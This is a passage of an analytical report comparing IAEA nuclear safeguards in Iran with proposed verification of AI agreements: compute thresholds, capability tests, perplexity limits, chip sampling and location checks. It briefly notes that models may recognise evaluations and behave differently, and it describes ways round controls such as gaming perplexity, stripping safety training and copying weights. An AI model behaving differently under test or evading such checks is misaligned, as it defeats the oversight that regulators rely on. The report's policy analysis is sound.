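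The IAEA has lost this continuity for all the declared material at the bombed sites. It wrote in 2026 that it could not give any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate for one day in June 2025, though news reports often present it as Iran's current stock. Since then Iran may have moved some of the uranium or enriched it further, and the bombing may have buried or scattered some.

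The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, thinks the 60% stock probably survived the strikes of June 2025 (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance, and the agency asked to verify what was inside. The images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying, and the agency says it cannot confirm the purpose of activity at the damaged plants without entering them.

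Regaining access will not fully close the gap. Suppose Iran eventually reports that a tenth of the 60% uranium was lost in the bombing. That would be about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one SQ. Inspectors would have to decide whether someone had taken it or whether it was really in the rubble, in chemical forms nobody had weighed. They faced a similar question at Japan's plutonium plants, where the missing material might have been in the gloveboxes, but there the operator was cooperating and the gloveboxes were intact.

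The evidence therefore gets worse over time, and inspectors can answer fewer questions if they visit after seventeen months than after one.

### An enrichment plant nobody has inspected

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning.

Inspectors still have not visited the plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is, whether it works or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), though a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location was still unknown. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked but gave no details of its contents.

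The reforms that followed Iraq were supposed to prevent this kind of surprise. Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in 2003, so it should have told the IAEA about the plant when it decided to build it. But Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021, and the agency maintains that it had no right to do so alone. Iran stopped applying the additional protocol the same month, so inspectors have had no complementary access for more than five years. They have not been able to enter the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, and the IAEA cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

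The missing HEU makes this matter more, because 60% uranium needs so little further enrichment that a small plant could enrich it to weapons grade. Inspectors in Iran may now face both the known stock and a hidden plant in the same tunnels.

### What the goals could do

The IAEA's letter of July 2025 shows the main benefit of a deadline, which is that the agency could call its return overdue by a general standard instead of complaining about one government. The one-month figure was decades old and applied to every country. Without it, the agency could have said only that it wanted to return soon, and Iran could have answered that six weeks was a short time after a war.

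The agency also used the goals to decide what to ask for first. In its reports, it repeatedly singles out the HEU and demands a report on the bombed sites before turning to details of the others. The SQ values support that order, because by that measure the 440.9 kg of HEU matters more than the 8,400 kg of uranium enriched to 5% or less.

But deadlines become less useful for ranking the material as the delay grows. After eight months, the IAEA described checks on both the low-enriched uranium and the HEU as long overdue. The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium would not justify that description by itself, though inspectors normally check enrichment plants more often than the goal requires. By mid-June 2026 the one-year deadline had also passed, so checks on every batch at the bombed sites were late. From then on, inspectors could judge which batch was most urgent only by quantity and enrichment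 level.

Missing a deadline also has no automatic consequence. The goals are performance targets for the agency's own work, so a missed deadline is not in itself a violation by Iran. Iran is in breach of its agreement because it refuses to provide the required reports and access. The IAEA can report such a breach to its board, which can send it to the Security Council, but in Iran's case this took a long time. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, because Iran had failed to explain undeclared material and activities at several sites. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the board then put off reporting the finding to the Council at successive meetings to give Iran time to change course.

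On 9 September 2026 the board finally voted, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. This was the first such report in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry blamed any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks may partly explain the missing inspections, but they cannot explain a finding that the board made before they happened.

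The report came almost fifteen months after the finding, while a prepared government could turn an HEU compound into weapon parts in one to three weeks. The delay may have been the right diplomatic choice, since a quicker report might have led Iran to expel inspectors from Bushehr as well. But governments can take far longer to respond than any time saved by faster detection.

The Security Council's involvement did not get inspectors into the tunnels either. The Council's earlier resolutions, back in force since September 2025, already required Iran to suspend enrichment and let the IAEA verify the suspension. Iran regards their return as void. Murphy (2026) reported from Vienna, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that two months after the board's vote inspectors had been only to Bushehr.

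## Choosing a quantity to count in AI

An agreement to limit AI would need its own version of the significant quantity (SQ), so that inspectors knew how much of something should concern them. The SQ works because plutonium is a physical material, outsiders can measure it, and a kilogram is as dangerous now as it was in 1977. Specialists also agree that the figure refers to a particular harm, a bomb, though they dispute whether making one takes 8 kg or 4 kg of plutonium.

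Governments, researchers and AI companies have suggested measuring four things in AI: the number of chips a developer holds, the number of arithmetic operations it uses to train a model (training compute), what the model can do, and how well the model predicts text. None of these has all the advantages that plutonium has as a quantity to count.

| | Physical | Outsiders can measure it | Stable over the years | Tied to harm |
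|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes | Yes, with large errors at bulk plants | Yes | Yes |
| Chips | Yes | Yes, once they find them | Partly | Weakly |
| Training compute | No | Only with the developer's records | No | Weakly |
| Capability | No | Partly, through tests | No | Most directly |
| Text prediction | No | Yes, with access to the model | Partly | Weakly |

### Chips

Developers usually train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, much as the effective kilogram puts plutonium and uranium on one scale.

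The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a very low chip limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

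A 2023 US executive order set its reporting limit far higher, at clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Reaching that limit would take roughly 100,000 H100s. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

The two limits are about 6,000 times apart, partly because MIRI wants a halt and the order only asked for a report. The gap also reflects how little anyone knows about how many chips are dangerous, as no number of chips corresponds to one catastrophe the way 8 kg corresponds to one bomb.

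Chips are much easier to track than to rank by danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that only one to three companies in the world can carry out many of the steps in making chips. By contrast, each good subject to nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. An inspectorate could therefore start with the factories' sales records, a better starting point than the IAEA had with uranium.

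### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes the EU's two thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose AI. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though the developer can contest this.

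California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies above 10²⁶ training operations. MIRI's draft sets lower limits, including a separate one for post-training, the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

| Rule | Training compute above | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²² | An international coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | The model normally counts as general-purpose AI |
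| MIRI draft | 10²³ in post-training | Ban |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents |

MIRI's draft would ban training runs that use more than a hundredth of the compute at which California asks for a report. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They estimate that training two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as much compute as the ban would allow. The draft would let people keep using existing models but not train new ones on that scale.

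An inspector can weigh plutonium, but cannot tell from a finished model how many operations training it took. Ansari notes that the EU and the US order both relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that neither established an independent technical way to check them.

Outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the models the company had released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both statements could be true, because "most" leaves room for a few much larger models, but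 a tenfold difference is a lot to leave to a company's discretion.

Sacks was objecting to a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs as frontier systems. He complained that it would eventually cover start-ups far below the real frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the 10²⁵ threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He added that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some capable models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

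Both men have a point about who would bear the burden. A wasteful developer can cross a compute limit with a mediocre model, while an efficient developer can train a better one without reaching it. Any fixed limit also gives developers a reason to stop just below it, as the 20% enrichment line does for makers of reactor fuel.

### A limit that goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Analysts can make such an estimate, according to the research institute Epoch AI, by combining the results of many tests into one capability score for each model, adding data on the compute each model took, and working out statistically how much of the improvement came from better software.

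If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, an equally capable one will take the following amount after t years:

10²⁵ ÷ 6ᵗ

The right-hand column of the table shows what would have happened to the SQ for plutonium if bomb-makers had improved as quickly.

| Years later | FLOP for the same capability | Plutonium for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 8 kg |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 kg |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 220 g |
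| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 37 g |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 6 g |

After about 15 months, a model that would once have counted as a systemic risk in the EU could be trained with too little compute to fall under MIRI's ban. After two years, training it would take not much more compute than the EU guidelines' minimum for a general-purpose model. Before the end of the fourth year, it would take less than the level at which MIRI wants any monitoring.

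In 1994, Cochran and Paine asked the IAEA to cut its plutonium value eightfold, and the value is still 8 kg. The IAEA has never had to revise a value as quickly as an AI inspectorate might. If the AI value had to fall sixfold a year, the inspectorate would need an eightfold cut every 14 months.

The real rate is unlikely to be so steady. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The index measures overall progress, including gains from more compute, so this does not show that efficiency itself improved faster.

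The efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP but by only 10% at 10²⁰. If many techniques work like this, the lower rows of the table are too pessimistic, because someone with few chips would gain less from them. But even a much slower rate of improvement would make a fixed limit obsolete within a few years.

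Anthropic's disclosure suggests this has already begun. When Belfield wrote in 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP was more compute than any training run had used. Two years later, Anthropic was advancing the frontier with models trained on less than that. Algorithms have improved significantly, which Belfield had warned would make the case for governing AI through compute much weaker.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, backslashN drew the same conclusion about international agreements, calling the figure "really bad news" for plans that rely on verifying compute. One such plan would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs fewer chips than planners assumed, clusters outside the monitoring system become dangerous sooner.

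An agreement could allow for the drift by changing the limit, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Belfield expected thresholds to rise over time so that they would cover only a few frontier systems. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

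A limit can be raised to keep the number of regulated companies small, or lowered to keep the permitted danger roughly constant. The SQ serves the second purpose, so an agreement modelled on nuclear safeguards would have to lower its limit every year and cover more developers each time. Scher and colleagues would try to avoid this by also restricting research on better algorithms. But research gives inspectors far less to count than a hall full of chips does, so they would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restriction.

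### Capability

Capability is the closest of the four to the harm. A government that fears AI-designed pathogens mainly wants to know whether a model can help design one, however much compute was used to build it.

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have released it. Belfield gives this as the main reason governments use compute rather than capabilities. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model already exists and someone could steal it.

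The tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, appeared in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and that the practical ceiling is about 93% because some of the questions contain errors. A treaty that banned models scoring above 95% would therefore never have banned any model.

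Epoch AI's combined score avoids this problem by adding harder tests as models approach the maximum score on old ones. But its units are arbitrary. On one of its scales, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, and on another, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The scores also can't be added like kilograms of plutonium. Two stores with half an SQ each together hold enough plutonium for one bomb, but two models with half the dangerous score are not equivalent to one model with the full score.

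A model may also behave differently during a test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that he expects models to become better at recognising when someone is evaluating or training them. If a model can recognise a test, a harmless result is weaker evidence that it will be harmless in use.

Capability tests could still help inspectors update a compute limit. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest lowering the limit whenever a new model matches a known level of performance with less compute. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP and a new model performed as well as one trained at that limit but used only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would drop to 2 × 10²⁴. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They also do not trust tests as the main trigger, because nobody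 can test for a danger they have not thought of.

This seems the best use of capability scores, though it would not show that the original limit was set in the right place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors could prove a model stayed below a compute limit or a test score without showing that the rule addressed the risk. The IAEA has the same problem in justifying its 8 kg threshold, but a weapons laboratory can work out whether that amount is too high.

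### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of two means that the model does as well as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities mostly appear when models get better at prediction, and published OpenAI's figures. He wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

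Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

A perplexity limit would solve part of the drift problem. If developers find a way to reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute, a compute limit becomes six times too loose, but a perplexity limit would not need to change. Perplexity is also continuous, so nobody has to guess which skills will matter.

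Kaplan's reply accepts that loss is a useful research tool but finds three faults with it as a limit. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as summarised in Japanese by oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much that leaves out:

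| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

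Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data similarly. The company's pretraining scores barely moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so almost all the progress in that time came from other kinds of training. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good measure to track alongside others.

The second fault is that a developer could manipulate the figure. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but under this limit they would want them to look bad at prediction. They could change the mix of training text or the format of the test. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures are easier to game,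 but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be trivial. An inspector could make this harder by choosing fresh text after training had finished.

Units can also make comparisons misleading, even if no one intends to deceive. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and Anthropic's models split the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. OpenAI staff answered that this would be easy to correct for, and dividing by the number of characters instead would remove most of the discrepancy. The published curves also differ in that each company measured the loss on its own data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the curves' shapes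 are comparable.

The third fault Kaplan identifies is the most serious. If a treaty limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would cover more of the danger but bring back the difficulties of testing for capability. A perplexity limit could work as one condition among several, but on its own it would be a poor substitute for the SQ.

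### Compute as a first filter

Compute remains the most practical quantity to start with. Ansari lists three advantages: large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. A developer also knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use. Belfield reported in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and that each did so once or twice a year, so a regulator would not have to bother everyone else.

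A first filter is only used to decide who gets a closer look, so the quantity it measures can be loosely related to harm as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold. The main objection to using compute is that too many dangerous models can fall below it, even if developers report their compute honestly.

The simplest way around the filter is to copy a finished model. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, unlike one who takes plutonium, so an inspector would find no files missing and the material unaccounted for would be zero.

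Many developers publish their weights deliberately. Gomes reports that the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions of some of them on ordinary computers. Limits on training compute don't affect someone who downloads a model.

People can also change a model cheaply after its main training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and a change this small would not qualify. Even MIRI's limit on post-training is far too high to catch it.

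In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, usually larger, model. Suppose training the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP and training the small one takes 10²³. The small model's total looks harmless, though the model benefits from a training run a thousand times bigger. A rule could add some of the large model's compute to the small model's total, but inspectors would then have to find out where the training text came from.

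These gaps weaken the filter, but it is still useful. Someone has to train the original model before anyone can copy, modify or distil it, and a large training run is hard to hide. The filter can therefore give inspectors a chance to examine the original before its weights leave the training site. After that, counting compute does little to control what happens to them.

### Finished weights and idle chips

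The IAEA's split between direct-use and indirect-use material has a reasonable counterpart in AI:

| Nuclear material | Closest match in AI | Work left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use, such as separated plutonium | Weights of a capable, finished model | Load them onto chips |
| Irradiated direct-use, such as spent fuel | Weights of a raw model after pretraining | Post-training |
| Indirect-use, such as natural uranium | Chips that are not training anything | A complete training run |

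The ranking makes sense for setting priorities. Finished weights could be in use within hours, so they deserve the closest attention. A raw model has already passed the stage that once took nearly all the compute, much as uranium at 19.75% has been through most of its enrichment. MIRI's draft partly reflects this, because it allows only a tenth as much compute for post-training as for training overall.

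The comparison with nuclear material fails on quantity, because one copy of the weights is enough and a second adds nothing. A significant quantity (SQ) of weights could therefore only be one copy. How much harm someone can do with that copy depends partly on how many chips they have to run it on. Chips are used both to train new models and to run existing ones, whereas centrifuges help make the material for a bomb but play no part in setting it off.

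For weights, physical protection is a better nuclear model than accounting, because accounting cannot show that weights have been copied. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop criminal hacking groups, and the two above it are meant to stop attacks by governments.

Chips suit accountancy better, but counting them would not reveal a change in use that puts them in a different danger class. A data centre can run a model for customers during the day and train a new one at night, just as a centrifuge plant declared for reactor fuel can switch to producing weapon-grade uranium.

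Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose measuring how AI companies use their chips. Each company would log the hours its chips spend on each task and publish the share spent on making models more capable. In their example, an agreement cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. At a company with 500,000 chips, that error could hide the full-time work of 30,000, much as measurement error could hide missing plutonium at Rokkasho.

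## Setting inspection intervals and samples for AI computing

An AI inspectorate that counts chips and operations would also have to decide how often to visit each data centre and how many chips to check there. The IAEA decides how often to visit based on conversion time and calculates its sample sizes with a formula. Both methods can be adapted to chips, but neither works for a model's finished weights.

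### How long a cluster needs

For chips, conversion time can mean the time a diverted cluster needs to reach the computing limit in an agreement:

conversion time = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

The IAEA assumes that a government has prepared everything except the nuclear material. The AI version should likewise assume that the developer has its data, code and staff ready. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. This is 40% of the rate that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes for an H100 at full use, since chips in a real cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. The conversion times are then:

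| Limit | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

The first row matters because MIRI's draft treaty limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP. A developer that already has a raw model could reach that limit in three days with 1,000 chips.

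The number of chips would determine the deadline for a data centre, whereas the amount of nuclear material hardly affects the IAEA's deadlines. An inspectorate would therefore have to set a separate interval for each size of site and shorten it whenever the owner installed more chips.

It would also have to count several sites as one if their chips could work on the same model. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this kind of training can keep up with the largest models.

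### Visits to large and small sites

If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and inspectors may not leave a site alone for longer than its conversion time, they need to make the following visits:

| Chips at the site | Longest interval | Visits per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 2 |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 13 |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 127 |

A site with 10,000 chips would need about as many visits as a plutonium store. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would be simpler to give the inspectors a permanent office.

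These intervals are the longest that could be justified, and they have the weakness Cochran found in the IAEA's goals. A developer that began training just after one visit could finish just before the next. Shorter intervals would help more here than they do with plutonium, because a diverted chip can stay in the same building and keep working. If inspectors visited the 10,000-chip site every two weeks, they would see any forbidden run before it was much more than half finished and know which machines to switch off.

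*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Thirteen visits a year to each would total between 4,400 and 17,200, compared with the nearly 3,000 in-field verifications the IAEA made in 2025. The data-centre estimate dates from 2023 and includes sites that do no AI work, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

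The intervals would shrink over time. Shavit allows for chips three times as fast as the H100 within several years, which would cut the 29-day interval to about ten days. The inspectorate would also have to lower the limit as algorithms improved. If it divided the limit by six each year to match the estimated gain in efficiency, a site with 1,000 chips would go from two visits a year to eight after one year and 46 after two.

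Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the computing limit. The panel would also have to revise the inspection schedule.

### Finding one misused chip among a million

The sampling rule for cans of plutonium also works for chips. If a developer misuses r of its N chips, and inspectors accept a probability β of missing all of them, the rule becomes:

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

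For a stock of a million chips, it gives roughly these sample sizes:

| Misused chips | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 690 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 6,900 | 22,800 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends almost entirely on the share that the developer misuses. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are misused, inspectors need to check about 230 to find one.

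Training slowly on fewer chips does little to help a developer avoid discovery. A developer with 10,000 chips reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so inspectors need 230 checks every 29 days, or about 2,900 a year. With 1,000 chips, inspectors need 2,300 checks but have 290 days to make them, which is again about 2,900 a year. Shavit reached the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which a longer training run improved the developer's chance of escaping by less than 5%.

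The two rules therefore combine into one:

checks per year ≈ training runs the chips could complete in a year × ln(1/β)

A million chips could complete about 1,260 training runs a year at the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors would need 2.3 checks per run. They need the same number of measurements per significant quantity (SQ) in a large plutonium store. A training run that reaches the limit is therefore a good counterpart to the SQ for planning samples.

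### A check must recognise misuse

These calculations assume that an inspector who picks a misused chip can tell it was misused. Inspectors can identify an empty plutonium container with a scale or a radiation detector. But a chip used last month to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used for permitted work, unless something recorded what it did.

If a check detects misuse only half the time, inspectors need 460 checks instead of 230. If it detects misuse one time in ten, they need 2,300. If it never detects misuse, even checking all million chips would not reveal any.

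False alarms are another problem. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, at least where the data centre cooperates. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the chips doing other work, a sample of 230 chips, 1% of them misused, would produce about two correct detections and 11 false alarms. Inspectors would still have to find out whether the training it detected was allowed.

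### Shavit's logging chips

Shavit's 2023 paper is the origin of the idea of sampling AI chips in this way, and most of it concerns how to make a check informative. The proposal works in five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It calculates a short fingerprint of the copy, called a hash, and stores it where the owner cannot change it.
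2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce a training record that accounts for it.
5. On computers that both sides trust, the inspectors and the developer test whether that training would really have produced those weights.

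If the record passes, inspectors can work out how much computing the run used and what kind of data went into it, without the developer handing over the model. The fingerprints resemble the "mailbox" declarations at nuclear fuel plants, because the developer must commit to them before it knows which chips the inspectors will pick.

A fingerprint from early in a run doesn't prove that the run broke the limit, since the developer could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore calculates how many samples inspectors need to catch runs that reach twice the limit. Catching runs earlier means detecting smaller ones, which takes more checks. The table shows some of Shavit's results for a 90% chance of detection within a month, assuming H100s at full use.

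| Size of training run | Checks per year among 100,000 chips | Checks per year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the middle row would rise to about 232,000 checks. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so the job would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 in 2021.

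That encouraging comparison holds only for limits of about 10²⁵ FLOP or higher. At 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's draft would ban training, the same inspectorate would need about 2,300 people. If the limit started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell sixfold each year, the inspectorate would need more than 8,000 people after two years. There are also more chips to check than Shavit assumed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

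The fifth step is unfinished. Shavit did not settle how to reliably detect a forged training record, and Ansari wrote in 2026 that the method still needs research and development. Shavit also had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and proposed exempting some chips until someone found a way.

### Checking where chips are

Governments could start checking where chips are much sooner than they could check how the chips are used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes measures that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. In one, officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the chips' owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate.

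The sampling rule works well here because a chip that has left the country is hard to deliver on time. If 10,000 of a million exported chips had been diverted, 230 requests would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The burden on owners would be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its advanced chips each year because of faults. At that rate, the owners of a million chips would already be replacing about 4,500 a year.

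Another measure times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip must be near the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

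These checks would not find a misused chip that stayed where it belonged. Avellar and Grunewald offer only two near-term options for checking how chips are used. Sellers could compare a customer's declared purpose with its known business, or auditors could examine how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of the first option as low and the second as medium.

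Random sampling also requires a complete list to draw from. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has identified house only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a dedicated effort would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

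A hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP about once a month, and sampling at other sites would not reveal it. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on how chips are used can cover only the chips that inspectors monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focus more on known sites than on hidden ones, although the search for hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as the computing limit falls.

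### Six ways to learn what chips are doing

In 2025, Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of verification for agreements covering the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Needs development, and perhaps new chips |
| Taps on the network | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
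| Sensors beside the chips | Whether power use and other readings fit the declared work | Needs development, but could be added to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees choose to report | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Violations that employees reveal through inconsistent answers | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Violations that a government tries to conceal | Already exists |

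Baker and his co-authors think that each layer, fully developed, could provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own. They expect that it will still be possible to circumvent the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they give no date for that. If the security features in today's chips prove too weak, governments might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

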